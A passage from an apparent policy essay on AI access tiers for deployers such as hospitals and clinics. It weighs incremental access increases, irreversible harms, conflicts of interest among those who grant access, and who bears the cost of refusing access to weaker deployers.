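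It may also be possible to find the right level without measuring capacity first. Suppose each of the three deployers starts at an access level of 1, goes up one step at a time, and takes one step back as soon as harm increases. They end up at 2, 5 and 8, with average harm of 2.04, which is lower than with two tiers. A hospital could do the same by adding one ward at a time and watching for staff who approve AI decisions without reading them.

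The method works only if harm appears quickly and the deployer can undo it. Loss of skill may take years to notice, a thief keeps the records he has copied, and a government that has gained too much power may refuse to return to the previous level. A deployer could also stop too early if its harm rises and then falls at higher levels, as it does for Qi and Wang's overconfident worker.

Another objection is that whoever sets the levels gains power over everyone else. A developer could call a competitor incapable and refuse it access, or overrate a customer who spends a lot. Even an honest developer will grant too little access if it is blamed for accidents but not for untreated patients, or too much if it earns money from each use. Having different bodies assess risks and decide on access could be a partial remedy. EFSA, for example, assesses the risks of foods, while the European Commission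 and national governments decide what to allow. Published criteria and a right of appeal would also make favouritism harder, but they would slow decisions down, and a small clinic may not be able to afford an appeal.

People who had no part in the decision bear much of the harm from a refusal. If a regulator protects the weakest deployer by giving everyone an access level of about 3, the strongest deployer's harm rises from 1.11 to 2.53, and its patients or customers may suffer most of the increase. If the regulator instead gives each deployer the access it can handle, the weakest gets the least, and that deployer may be a rural clinic whose patients have nowhere else to go. Even at its best access level, its harm is 3.10, nearly three times that of the strongest. Limiting its access prevents a worse outcome, but only staff, training and better security would bring its patients closer to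 what others already have.
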